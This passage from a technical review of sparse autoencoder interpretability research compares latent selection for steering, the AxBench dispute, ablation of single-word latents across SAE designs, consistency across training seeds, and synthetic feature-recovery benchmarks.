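1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows which tokens the direction would promote if no later layer changed it. Keep the top 20.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the latent.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. With rank $r$, probability $p$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, calculate $(1 - r/V)\,p$, and subtract the same quantity without amplification.

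A latent at layer 22 whose top tokens were all forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A latent at layer 8 had forms of "primary" as its top tokens and fired on that word, but its output score was almost 0. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latents with high output scores were mostly in the later layers of both Gemma models, and few latents were good at both detecting and promoting their tokens.

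Wang and colleagues propose a simpler selector that doesn't use the logit lens. They amplify a latent after a neutral phrase and measure the change in *token confidence*. In their default version, this is

$$\Delta C = -\log p'_{\text{top}} + \log p_{\text{top}}$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ and $p'_{\text{top}}$ are the probabilities of the most likely next token before and after amplification. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.10. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, $\Delta C$ is 1.39. The researchers keep latents with large changes in either direction. Like the gradient attribution described earlier, both selectors judge a latent by its effect on the output and not by when it fires.

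| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting the most interpretable tenth of the latents instead lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and raised it by 10% on Qwen. After selection by token confidence, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score dropped to 0.08, not significantly different from 0.

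These gains are probably somewhat too large. For each SAE, the researchers tried several subsets, from a single latent to a fifth of the ranking, and kept the one that steered best. The best of several small, noisy averages tends to be high partly by luck. The paper's headline improvement of 52.52% over output scores is the difference between two percentage gains, each relative to no selection, whereas dividing the scores in the table gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

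### Differences between the designs

The paper reports steering scores for each design but not for each sparsity level. Each figure below is an average over six SAEs, whose L0 values are roughly the same from one design to the next, so sparsity is matched on average. "Selected" means selected by token confidence.

| Design | Gemma-2-2B: all | Selected | Qwen-2.5-3B: all | Selected | Gemma-2-9B: all | Selected |
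|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.133 | 0.516 | 0.194 | 0.464 | 0.161 | 0.353 |
| TopK | 0.142 | 0.301 | 0.192 | 0.325 | 0.174 | 0.300 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.155 | 0.448 | 0.113 | 0.258 |
| Gated | 0.117 | 0.303 | 0.132 | 0.395 | 0.122 | 0.143 |
| ReLU | 0.142 | 0.280 | 0.183 | 0.364 | 0.140 | 0.393 |

Without selection, the best and worst designs score 0.025 apart on Gemma-2-2B and about 0.06 apart on the other two models. Selection raises the average score by 0.15 to 0.23, so the choice of latents matters much more than the choice of design. The designs' steering scores also don't follow their order on the frontier. ReLU SAEs, which reconstruct worst in *SAEBench*, steered better than gated and JumpReLU SAEs on all three models and tied with TopK for first on Gemma-2-2B.

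After selection, the designs' scores differed by 0.14 to 0.28, about as much as selection changed the average. BatchTopK gained most consistently. Only its score more than doubled on every model, and it ranked first on two models and second on the third. The order of the other designs changed from model to model. Gated SAEs ranked second on Gemma-2-2B and last on Gemma-2-9B, while ReLU SAEs ranked fourth on the two smaller models and first on the largest.

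BatchTopK's lead may not reflect a better design. It came last on Qwen when latents were selected by output score. For Gemma-2-9B, an appendix gives its score after the same selection as 0.424, not 0.353, so a gap of about that size (0.07) between two designs is weak evidence of a real difference. Wang and colleagues found significant differences between the selection methods across all 90 SAEs, but they report no such test between designs. The designs were also tested on different concepts, because each SAE supplied its own 100 latents and descriptions. An SAE whose sample contains many concepts like "energy" has an easier task than one with many like "the word 'from'".

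The averages could also hide a real benefit of a better frontier. *SAEBench* found clear differences between the designs only below an L0 of 100, and four of the six sparsity levels in this study lie above that. Any steering improvement from a better frontier would probably appear mainly at L0 50 and 80, and averaging in the other four levels would dilute it. Separate scores for those two levels would be far more informative than another selection method.

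### The dispute over AxBench

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple methods steer better than SAEs. Every SAE in their benchmark used JumpReLU, so the dispute that followed is about SAEs in general and how to choose latents, and has little bearing on which design is best.

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents from two layers. The table compares their scores with those from *AxBench*. DiffMean steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

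| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to better feature selection, but some of the gain appeared before they selected any features. At layer 20, selection accounts for 0.253 of the 0.355 gain. At layer 31, it accounts for only 0.083 of 0.330, and the rest came from repeating the experiment. The researchers suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge caused this. Either would make small differences between steering scores hard to trust, including those between SAE designs.

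The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Filtering removes the concepts whose latents have low output scores, so the last row covers fewer concepts than the rows for other methods. A user who wants to steer towards a removed concept would still have no good latent for it.

The reply by Jørgensen and Hansen changes the labels as well as the selection. They used two JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, for layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, each with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of only 10 or 11. They matched latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, instead of having a language model describe each latent. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches, considering only tags with enough posts and latents with an output score above 0.001. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas they report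 that Wu and colleagues used one value for all latents.

The scores, which the paper plots but doesn't list, were similar to LoRA's on several forums but below prompting's on the whole benchmark, so the "simple baselines" in the title don't include prompting, the simplest one. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so the better labels probably contributed more. Short tags may also make the task easier, because prompting improved with them too. But the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating alone, which easier concepts would not fully explain.

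Denser Gemma Scope SAEs steered about as well as the very sparse ones. The same method worked poorly with Llama Scope SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may depend on the model or the SAE suite.

Two other studies also report better steering with sparse autoencoders than *AxBench* would suggest. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered with the single most relevant latent and let the strength decay from token to token, because constant steering often made the model repeat one word. This beat a method much like DiffMean on mathematics benchmarks and matched it on a test of instruction following. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steering was still worse than a plain instruction in the prompt, and using several Eiffel Tower latents at once was hardly better than using one.

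It seems fair to conclude that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs, and that well-chosen latents can compete with some supervised methods.

### Why strong steering is weak evidence of use

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering is a causal experiment, so success would confirm a latent's label. Success does confirm that adding the direction can produce the concept, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when it processes ordinary text.

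One reason is the size of the edit. Suppose a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$, where $a$ is the strength of the latent's direction, and $a$ never exceeds 3 in ordinary text. The result is then always 0, so ablating the latent changes nothing. Steering that raises $a$ to 20 gives a result of 15 and could change the output completely. The edits in these studies can be very large. For example, Arad and colleagues calculate an output score by adding ten times the value of the most active latent on the prompt.

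A latent can also steer the model without any later layer using it, because the residual stream carries whatever an experimenter adds at layer 22 through to the final logits. If the latent's direction lines up with the output weights for "hair", adding it will make the model write about hair more often. Such latents tend to get high output scores. One could build a similar direction from the output weights alone, without an SAE, and it would not need to match anything the model represents while reading.

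Another weakness of the steering score is that it doesn't subtract what an unsteered answer would have scored. Wang and colleagues give the example of a ReLU latent with a steering score of 1.32 and the description "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any paragraph contains such words, so an unsteered answer might have scored well too. The judge also scores some answers too low. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "training" latent and asked for a picture of a house made of text characters, the model built it out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, but the judge gave the answer 0 points for the concept.

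A latent can steer a model successfully without closely matching a feature. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, gated SAEs edited names better than ReLU SAEs, although the gated SAEs' latents were somewhat less similar to the reference directions for those names.

Wang and colleagues also ran the RAVEL test, and all their Qwen SAEs scored very close to 0.5, about what an edit that does nothing would score. Yet the same SAEs had the highest average steering scores of the three models, with and without selection. Such uniform RAVEL scores could mean that the test failed on Qwen. If it didn't, these latents can push a topic into a text but can't change one fact about a city while leaving the others alone.

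## Deleting the same word feature under different autoencoders

In the steering study, Wang and colleagues tested each design on different concepts, which makes the designs hard to compare. Latents that respond to a single word avoid this problem. If two SAEs each have a latent for "triangle", an experimenter can ablate each in turn and compare the effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, Llama Scope and a set of community-made BatchTopK SAEs. Ablating a latent usually lowered its word's logit, but which design's latents had the larger effects depended on the SAEs' sparsity, their training and how the researchers measured the effect.

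### Finding latents for single words

One of the researchers' two detection methods uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly. A latent passes if its second-highest activation is at most 70% of its highest and at least 60% of the tokens are forms of one complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents pass, 91% of them in layer 0. They include latents for "triangle", "Manhattan" and "sovereign".

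The ablations used a method that needs only the decoder directions. It compares a latent's direction with every token's embedding (the model's input vector for that token) and takes the closest token as the latent's target. A latent passes if its cosine similarity with the target exceeds 0.2 and the target's lead over the runner-up is among the largest 1% in that layer. This method was necessary because the other one found almost no latents in Llama Scope, whose conversion from TopK to a fixed threshold changes the activation values.

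The measured share of single-word latents depends heavily on the detection method. By the activation method, they are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1-8B. By the decoder method, they are only twice as common, at 0.55% and 0.27% of latents. The decoder method also can't select more than 1% of a layer's latents, so shares near that ceiling can hardly differ. This weakens Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the activation function matters little at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where they found shares of 0.92% to 0.99% for five of the *SAEBench* designs. Only gated and p-anneal SAEs were clearly below the ceiling, at about 0.4%. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reimplemented the single-word detector for the same layer and found less than half the reported share, a difference that remains unexplained.

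Two latents matched to the same word may also have quite different directions. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the embedding of "triangle", their cosine similarity with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

### Necessity, anchoring and recovery

The intervention is ordinary zero ablation. At each token where latent $j$ fires, the researchers record how the ablation changes the logit $g_t$ of the target word $t$:

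$$\Delta = g_t(x - z_j d_j) - g_t(x)$$

They average this over every position where the latent fires in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, excluding latents that fire fewer than five times. A negative value means the latent was supporting the word.

$\Delta$ is a narrow test of what a word latent does. The latent for "triangle" fires on the word "triangle", where the model is already predicting the next token, so $\Delta$ measures how much deleting the latent reduces the model's support for repeating "triangle". The model probably uses the word's identity mainly to predict other words, such as "sides" or "angle", and $\Delta$ doesn't include those predictions.

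For each word latent, the researchers also ablated several control latents at the same positions. These controls came from the same SAE and had average activations within a factor of two of the word latent's. The researchers call a layer's word latents *necessary* if ablating them lowers the target logit significantly more than ablating the controls does, after a correction for testing 208 layers.

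*Anchoring* concerns the layers in between. A latent anchors a later layer if ablating it significantly changes the target word's logit-lens score at that layer.

*Recovery* is the share of latents whose target word keeps roughly the same rank among all tokens after the latent is ablated. The researchers read the rank with the logit lens at the ablated layer and call a latent "locally redundant" if the rank number at most doubles, with some allowance for words near the top. The name "recovery" is a little misleading, because the rank is read before any later layer could repair the damage. A latent counts as redundant if the rest of the activation still points towards the word, through either other latents or the reconstruction error. High recovery therefore suggests that the single latent is incomplete.

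The table shows results for the seven combinations that the researchers tested at nearly every layer. DeepSeek-R1 here is an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama.

| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Layers that anchor a later one | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 25 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 25 | 68% |
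| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 41 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 24 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 24 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 10 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 11 | 96% |

The drop is significant in 178 of the 208 layers, but most effects are tiny. A change of −0.002 lowers a word's odds by about 0.2%. The average drop is larger than the median drop because some latents have much larger effects, especially in late layers. For Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, the average change grows from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last.

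Effects on later layers show the opposite trend, with ablations in the first quarter of the model causing 4–16 times as much total disruption as ablations in the last quarter. Much of this difference may arise because early layers have more layers after them to disrupt, about seven times as many as late layers in a 26-layer model.

The decoder method could also produce part of the effect. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, one matrix serves as both the token embeddings and the output weights, so ablation can lower the word's logit directly through the residual stream, just as steering can raise it. To check this, Cho and colleagues ablated other latents that were equally aligned with the target word. At five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the 315 closest matches had a median effect of almost exactly zero, compared with −0.003 for word latents. Llama-3.1-8B had no close matches, but at layer 1 the nearest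 latents still lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for word latents. Much of that unusually large drop therefore isn't specific to word latents.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

Two of the comparisons match latents for the same word across two kinds of SAE on the same language model. One compares the BatchTopK SAEs with Gemma Scope across many layers. The other compares TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width at a single layer. The rank change is the average number of places the target word moves after ablation.

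| | BatchTopK and Gemma Scope | TopK and JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 627 | 142 |
| Language models | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Layers | 0 to 24 | 1 |
| Width | 32,768 and 16,384 | 18,432 for both |
| Rank change | 278 and 196 | 200 and 311 |
| p-value for rank change | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Effect on later layers | 15,537 and 8,554 | not reported |

BatchTopK latents had clearly larger downstream effects than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents, and a somewhat larger effect on rank. But JumpReLU latents moved the word further than TopK latents when width and layer were the same. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences, and that the training recipe is the remaining candidate.

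They also have more direct evidence for this from layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, where they compared the community SAE with Gemma Scope's. Both use JumpReLU, but ablation worsened the word's rank by a median factor of about 4.2 with the community SAE and 1.4 with Gemma Scope's (2.06 and 0.51 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). This difference is statistically much clearer than the one between TopK and JumpReLU.

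Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder directions can't be the whole explanation, though the researchers suggest that they make each edit smaller. Ablation subtracts the product $z_j d_j$, which stays the same if a direction's length is halved and the latent's value is doubled. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) included such rescaled copies as a check, and all 640 latents tested had matching effects. Normalisation can change an ablation only if it makes training find different latents.

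The results in the table may also be opposite because BatchTopK and TopK are different designs, or because the second comparison covers only one layer. BatchTopK led Gemma Scope by 324 places in layers 0 to 18 but by 112 overall, so the gap must shrink or reverse in later layers.

Agreement between the autoencoders also depends on the type of word. BatchTopK and Gemma Scope latents anchored about the same number of later layers in 93% of pairs for words from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words. At layer 22, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that word's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Two comparisons with different mixtures of words could therefore give different answers even if the recipes were identical.

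### How fitting choices affect an ablation

To isolate the effect of each training choice, Noël changed one at a time. He trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same initial weights, so each latent started out identical in all six. One SAE served as the reference. The others had a lower learning rate, a smaller $k$, a different data order, or a decoder that had to stay close to its starting point (with two degrees of strictness).

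Researchers often measure a latent at the token where it fires most strongly. In any two of these SAEs, only 13.9% of latents had the same strongest token. When Noël measured each SAE at its own strongest tokens, 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects came from latents behaving differently in different SAEs. At shared tokens, this share fell to about zero. On Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another way of choosing the shared tokens. Some apparent effects of the training recipe therefore come from measuring at different tokens.

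Released SAEs have the same problem. Across 15 pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer, only 30–48% of matched latents had the same strongest token.

This affects Cho and colleagues' results less, because they average over every position where a latent fires, and word latents fire mostly on their own word. But two latents for "al" could still fire on different occurrences of the word. Measuring both latents only where both fire would remove this difference.

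### Sparsity and the choice of measure

In the comparison at layer 1, the researchers also varied sparsity. All the SAEs in this table have the same width.

| Design | L0 | Average logit change |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

The average effect of deletion falls to a quarter for TopK as $k$ rises from 25 to 100, but stays the same for JumpReLU. TopK latents therefore look almost four times as necessary as JumpReLU latents at an L0 near 25, and slightly less necessary near 100. Which design's latents look more necessary depends on the sparsity level used for the comparison.

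The trend is strong only in the averages. Across individual latents, the rank correlation between sparsity and logit change is 0.077, so $k$ is a poor predictor of a particular latent's effect. A few latents with large effects at low $k$ might account for most of the trend.

The sparsity test also conflicts with the matched comparison. The researchers list the matched TopK SAE as having $k = 25$, the setting where TopK has its greatest lead by logit change in the sparsity test. In the matched comparison, which uses rank change, JumpReLU was ahead by more than half. The two tests don't cover exactly the same latents, since the matched comparison includes only words found in both SAEs, but the two measures can also give different results.

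When a word's logit drops, how far its rank falls depends on how many other tokens have similar logits. Suppose the logits of a 250,000-token vocabulary follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Near the middle, there are about 33,000 tokens per logit unit, so a word whose logit drops by 0.01 falls about 330 places. Twelve units above the middle, there are only about 11 tokens per unit, so a drop of 0.15 moves a word by one or two places. Average rank change therefore gives most weight to words to which the model already gave low probability.

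Llama Scope is a more extreme case. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a word latent lowers the logit by 1.83 on average, the largest drop at any layer of that model. Yet Cho and colleagues classify Llama Scope's latents as redundant, because 98% pass the recovery test across all layers. The doubling rule contributes to this, since a word at rank 3 fails the test if it falls to rank 10, whereas a word at rank 5,000 can fall another 4,000 places and pass. They also ran Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and the other SAEs only on GPT-2 and Gemma, so the contrast between "anchored" and "redundant" families could come from the language models.

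Noël compared a trained SAE's rarest latents with similarly rare latents from an untrained dictionary, and the result depended on the measure. The trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones by the raw change in the model's output, but 1.69 times the effect after dividing by the size of each edit. Both differences were statistically significant. A comparison of designs should report both measures, because the raw effect shows how much the model depends on a latent in ordinary text, while the effect per unit of edit shows how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction.

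### Larger effects and faithfulness

Even if one design's latents had larger effects on every measure, they wouldn't necessarily be more faithful. Suppose an activation contains the direction for "triangle" with strength 10. With 100 active latents, the "triangle" latent might supply 5, while latents for geometry, nouns and words starting with T supply the rest. With 25 active latents, some of those would be off, and the "triangle" latent might supply 9. Ablating it would have nearly twice the effect, although the language model hasn't changed.

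Noël found a similar pattern when varying $k$. In comparisons among six SAEs, the differences in ablation effect were largest when one of the pair had half the usual $k$. Noël attributes this to each active latent accounting for a larger share of the reconstruction, and warns that such a sparsity effect can be mistaken for an effect of training.

Whether the stronger "triangle" latent is better depends on what else it contains. If the additional 4 units represent only the word, the latent has become more complete. But a small budget also tends to make latents take on parts of related features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial data containing five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. At an L0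 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on some of the first feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary.

This is the hedging effect from the spelling experiments, but here it comes from too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary. Like absorption, this mixing can improve an SAE's tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. In a larger artificial example with 11 active features on average and an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

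For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between decoder directions as a sign of mixing. At layers 5 and 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this similarity rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200. They didn't test layer 1, where Cho and colleagues varied sparsity. If layer 1 behaves similarly, all the SAEs in the sparsity table have an L0 low enough for latents to mix, and the TopK SAE with the largest average effect is among the worst affected.

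The word experiments can't settle this because $\Delta$ measures only the effect on the target word. If ablating "triangle" at $k = 25$ also suppressed "square" and "angle", the latent's score wouldn't fall. Less sparse SAEs do better on tests that penalise side effects, such as TPP and RAVEL. Part of TopK's larger effect at $k = 25$ therefore probably comes from latents that are less specific to the target word. One could check this by subtracting the average logit change for closely related words from the change for the target.

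### Differences between training seeds

The matched comparisons also lack a control pair of SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Without one, we can't tell whether the difference between 200 and 311 places is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same design.

Early results from Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs can differ a lot. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, and set the threshold for a close match at a similarity of 0.7. Across nine SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no close match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, gated and ReLU SAEs each overlapped more across runs than TopK SAEs did.

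Gerasimov and colleagues later compared more designs on GPT-2. They call a latent stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it appears in at most 5%. The table shows their results for autoencoders with 16,384 latents and roughly equal L0.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
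| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Here, the designs that reconstruct best are the least reproducible. Longer training improves reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Reproducibility across seeds does not show that ReLU latents are the most faithful. ReLU SAEs also had the worst absorption in *SAEBench*, and a flaw that the L1 penalty causes in every run is reproducible too. Stability also seems to vary with the kind of latent. Descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones, while stable latents typically concern subjects such as single words. The word latents in the ablation study may therefore differ less between seeds than the overall percentages suggest.

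*Position* (2025) later reported an average similarity of about 0.82 between matched latents from TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, higher than for standard SAEs. This result is more favorable to TopK than Paulo and Belrose's, but doesn't directly contradict it, because they used different SAEs and measured the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7 rather than the average.

Several other choices affect consistency. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that adjusting each latent's bias to control how often it fires gives more consistent latents than TopK. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match in another run when the dictionary size was 512, but only 54.5% did when it was 32,768 and $k$ was twice as large. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that studies also differ in which sources of randomness they vary between runs, which makes their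 percentages hard to compare. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the suite, so it can't show how consistent latents are across seeds.

All these studies compare directions, and two latents with the same direction can still have different effects if they fire on different tokens. Li therefore compared ablations across seeds. The experiment used ReLU SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. If ablating a latent changes the model's output by $\delta$, and ablating its match from another seed changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

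$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. This happened for 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs in the three settings, and for none when Li shuffled the matches. In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of 512 pairs failed although both their encoder and decoder directions had similarities above 0.7.

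The same error at the SAE's own layer shows why. If the decoder directions have a similarity of $c$, the latents' values across tokens have a similarity of $\rho$, and the second latent's values are $r$ times as large overall, the error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this comes to 0.48, so the pair would fail at that layer despite having almost the same direction. In Li's experiments, an error of at most 0.25 at the SAE's layer correctly predicted the result at the model's output for about 99% of pairs.

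The SAEs with the most active latents, 552 on average, had the lowest pass rate, and those with the fewest, 76, had the highest. The settings also differed in layer and width, so sparsity may not be the reason. Li didn't test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. A version of this experiment with word latents in Gemma would need at least two seeds of each design to separate the design's effect from variation between runs.

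## Tests with known features and with random dictionaries

Most of the experiments so far lack two controls. The first is a known set of features to compare latents with. Nobody has a list of the features that Gemma or GPT-2 uses, so researchers can't check directly whether a latent matches one. Instead, they train SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. The second control is a random baseline, because a score on RAVEL or sparse probing is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary of random directions would score. To get this baseline, researchers stop part of an SAE from learning and run the usual tests on it.

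### Ablating features that are known in advance

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to squeeze 32 features into 8 dimensions and read them out again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The features differ in importance, and the network dropped the ten least important and kept the other 22. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the true direction of feature $i$. Bal then trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs on the vectors $h$, all with 128 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with $w_i$.

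| Design | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK reconstructed $h$ better than L1 at every sparsity level, but it recovered more features only in the sparsest SAEs. In the denser ones, its error was a fifth to a tenth of L1's, but it recovered no more features. An average input contains only about one of the 22 features, so an SAE with 13 active latents can reconstruct $h$ very well from directions that match none of the features.

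At an L0 near 4, Bal also repeated Gao and colleagues' shrinkage check, which corrects the latent values and changes nothing else. For the L1 SAE, this removed 91.2% of the reconstruction error and raised the values by 22.5% on average. For the TopK SAE, it removed 64.8% of the error and changed the average value by −0.05%, so TopK's values were imprecise but not biased. If we apply these reductions to the errors in the table, the L1 SAE ends up at about 0.0013 and the TopK SAE at about 0.0037. TopK's better reconstruction here seems to come entirely from its latent values. Its better recovery can't, because the correction leaves the decoder directions alone. (In language models, correcting the values closed only part of the gap, so shrinkage probably matters more in this small network.)

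The main experiment tested whether recovered features also pass an ablation test. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's, presented inputs that contained only that feature, and set the latent to zero. The *ablation specificity* is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. Bal ran this test on two TopK SAEs, a well-trained one with $k = 4$ and a degraded one with $k = 13$.

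The median specificity was 169 for the well-trained SAE and exactly 0 for the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired on 500 inputs containing their feature, so there was nothing to ablate. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The well-trained SAE had 2 causally inert latents out of 22 (9%).

Bal's abstract wrongly presents the 77% figure as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 bar. According to the paper's own analysis, only one of the 17 passed, and the other 16 were poor matches to begin with. Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the order of the computer's calculations. In the degraded SAE, 18 features then passed the bar, and 3 of their latents (17%) were inert. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 were inert, as before. Oddly, the degraded SAE now recovered 82% of the features, although the three earlier seeds had averaged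 11% and varied by only a few points. Bal notes that the new procedure leads to different final weights, but that hardly explains so large a jump.

All five inert latents in the second run are inert for the same reason. The network stores some features in pairs with opposite directions, like the two properties in $h = f_1 - f_2$. Features 1 and 8 are such a pair, and the SAE learned a single latent for both, pointing along feature 1. This latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because the encoder outputs only positive values. Ignoring the sign, its cosine similarity with feature 8 is 0.9997. Ablating it has no effect on feature 8, but subtracting its direction raises the output for feature 8 by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A latent can therefore pass a steering test and fail an ablation test for the same feature. If the matching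 had required the correct sign, all five features would have counted as missing from the dictionary instead.

The experiment doesn't separate an SAE's design from the quality of its training. Both SAEs are TopK with different values of $k$, and Bal never ran the ablations on the L1 SAE. Opposite pairs would cause the same problem for ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents can't be negative either. The failures specific to TopK occur when a latent drops out of the $k$ largest, and Bal thinks these account for most of the 17 cases in the first run.

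Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired, which left too few to estimate a rate.

### Which design recovers the most features

Larger artificial datasets let researchers compare more designs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent, and some features tend to occur together. Each activation contains 34 features on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

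The benchmark scores an SAE's directions by pairing latents with features one to one and averaging the cosine similarities. It separately scores the SAE's firing by how accurately each latent detects its closest feature, measured as an F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, although they explained less of the variance than most designs. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equal. The best F1 score for any SAE was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised classifiers.

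The study also shows that an SAE can have a better frontier but worse features. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance of any design but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered features less well. The SAEs were fitting the overlaps between features, which give a flexible encoder more ways to reconstruct the same vector.

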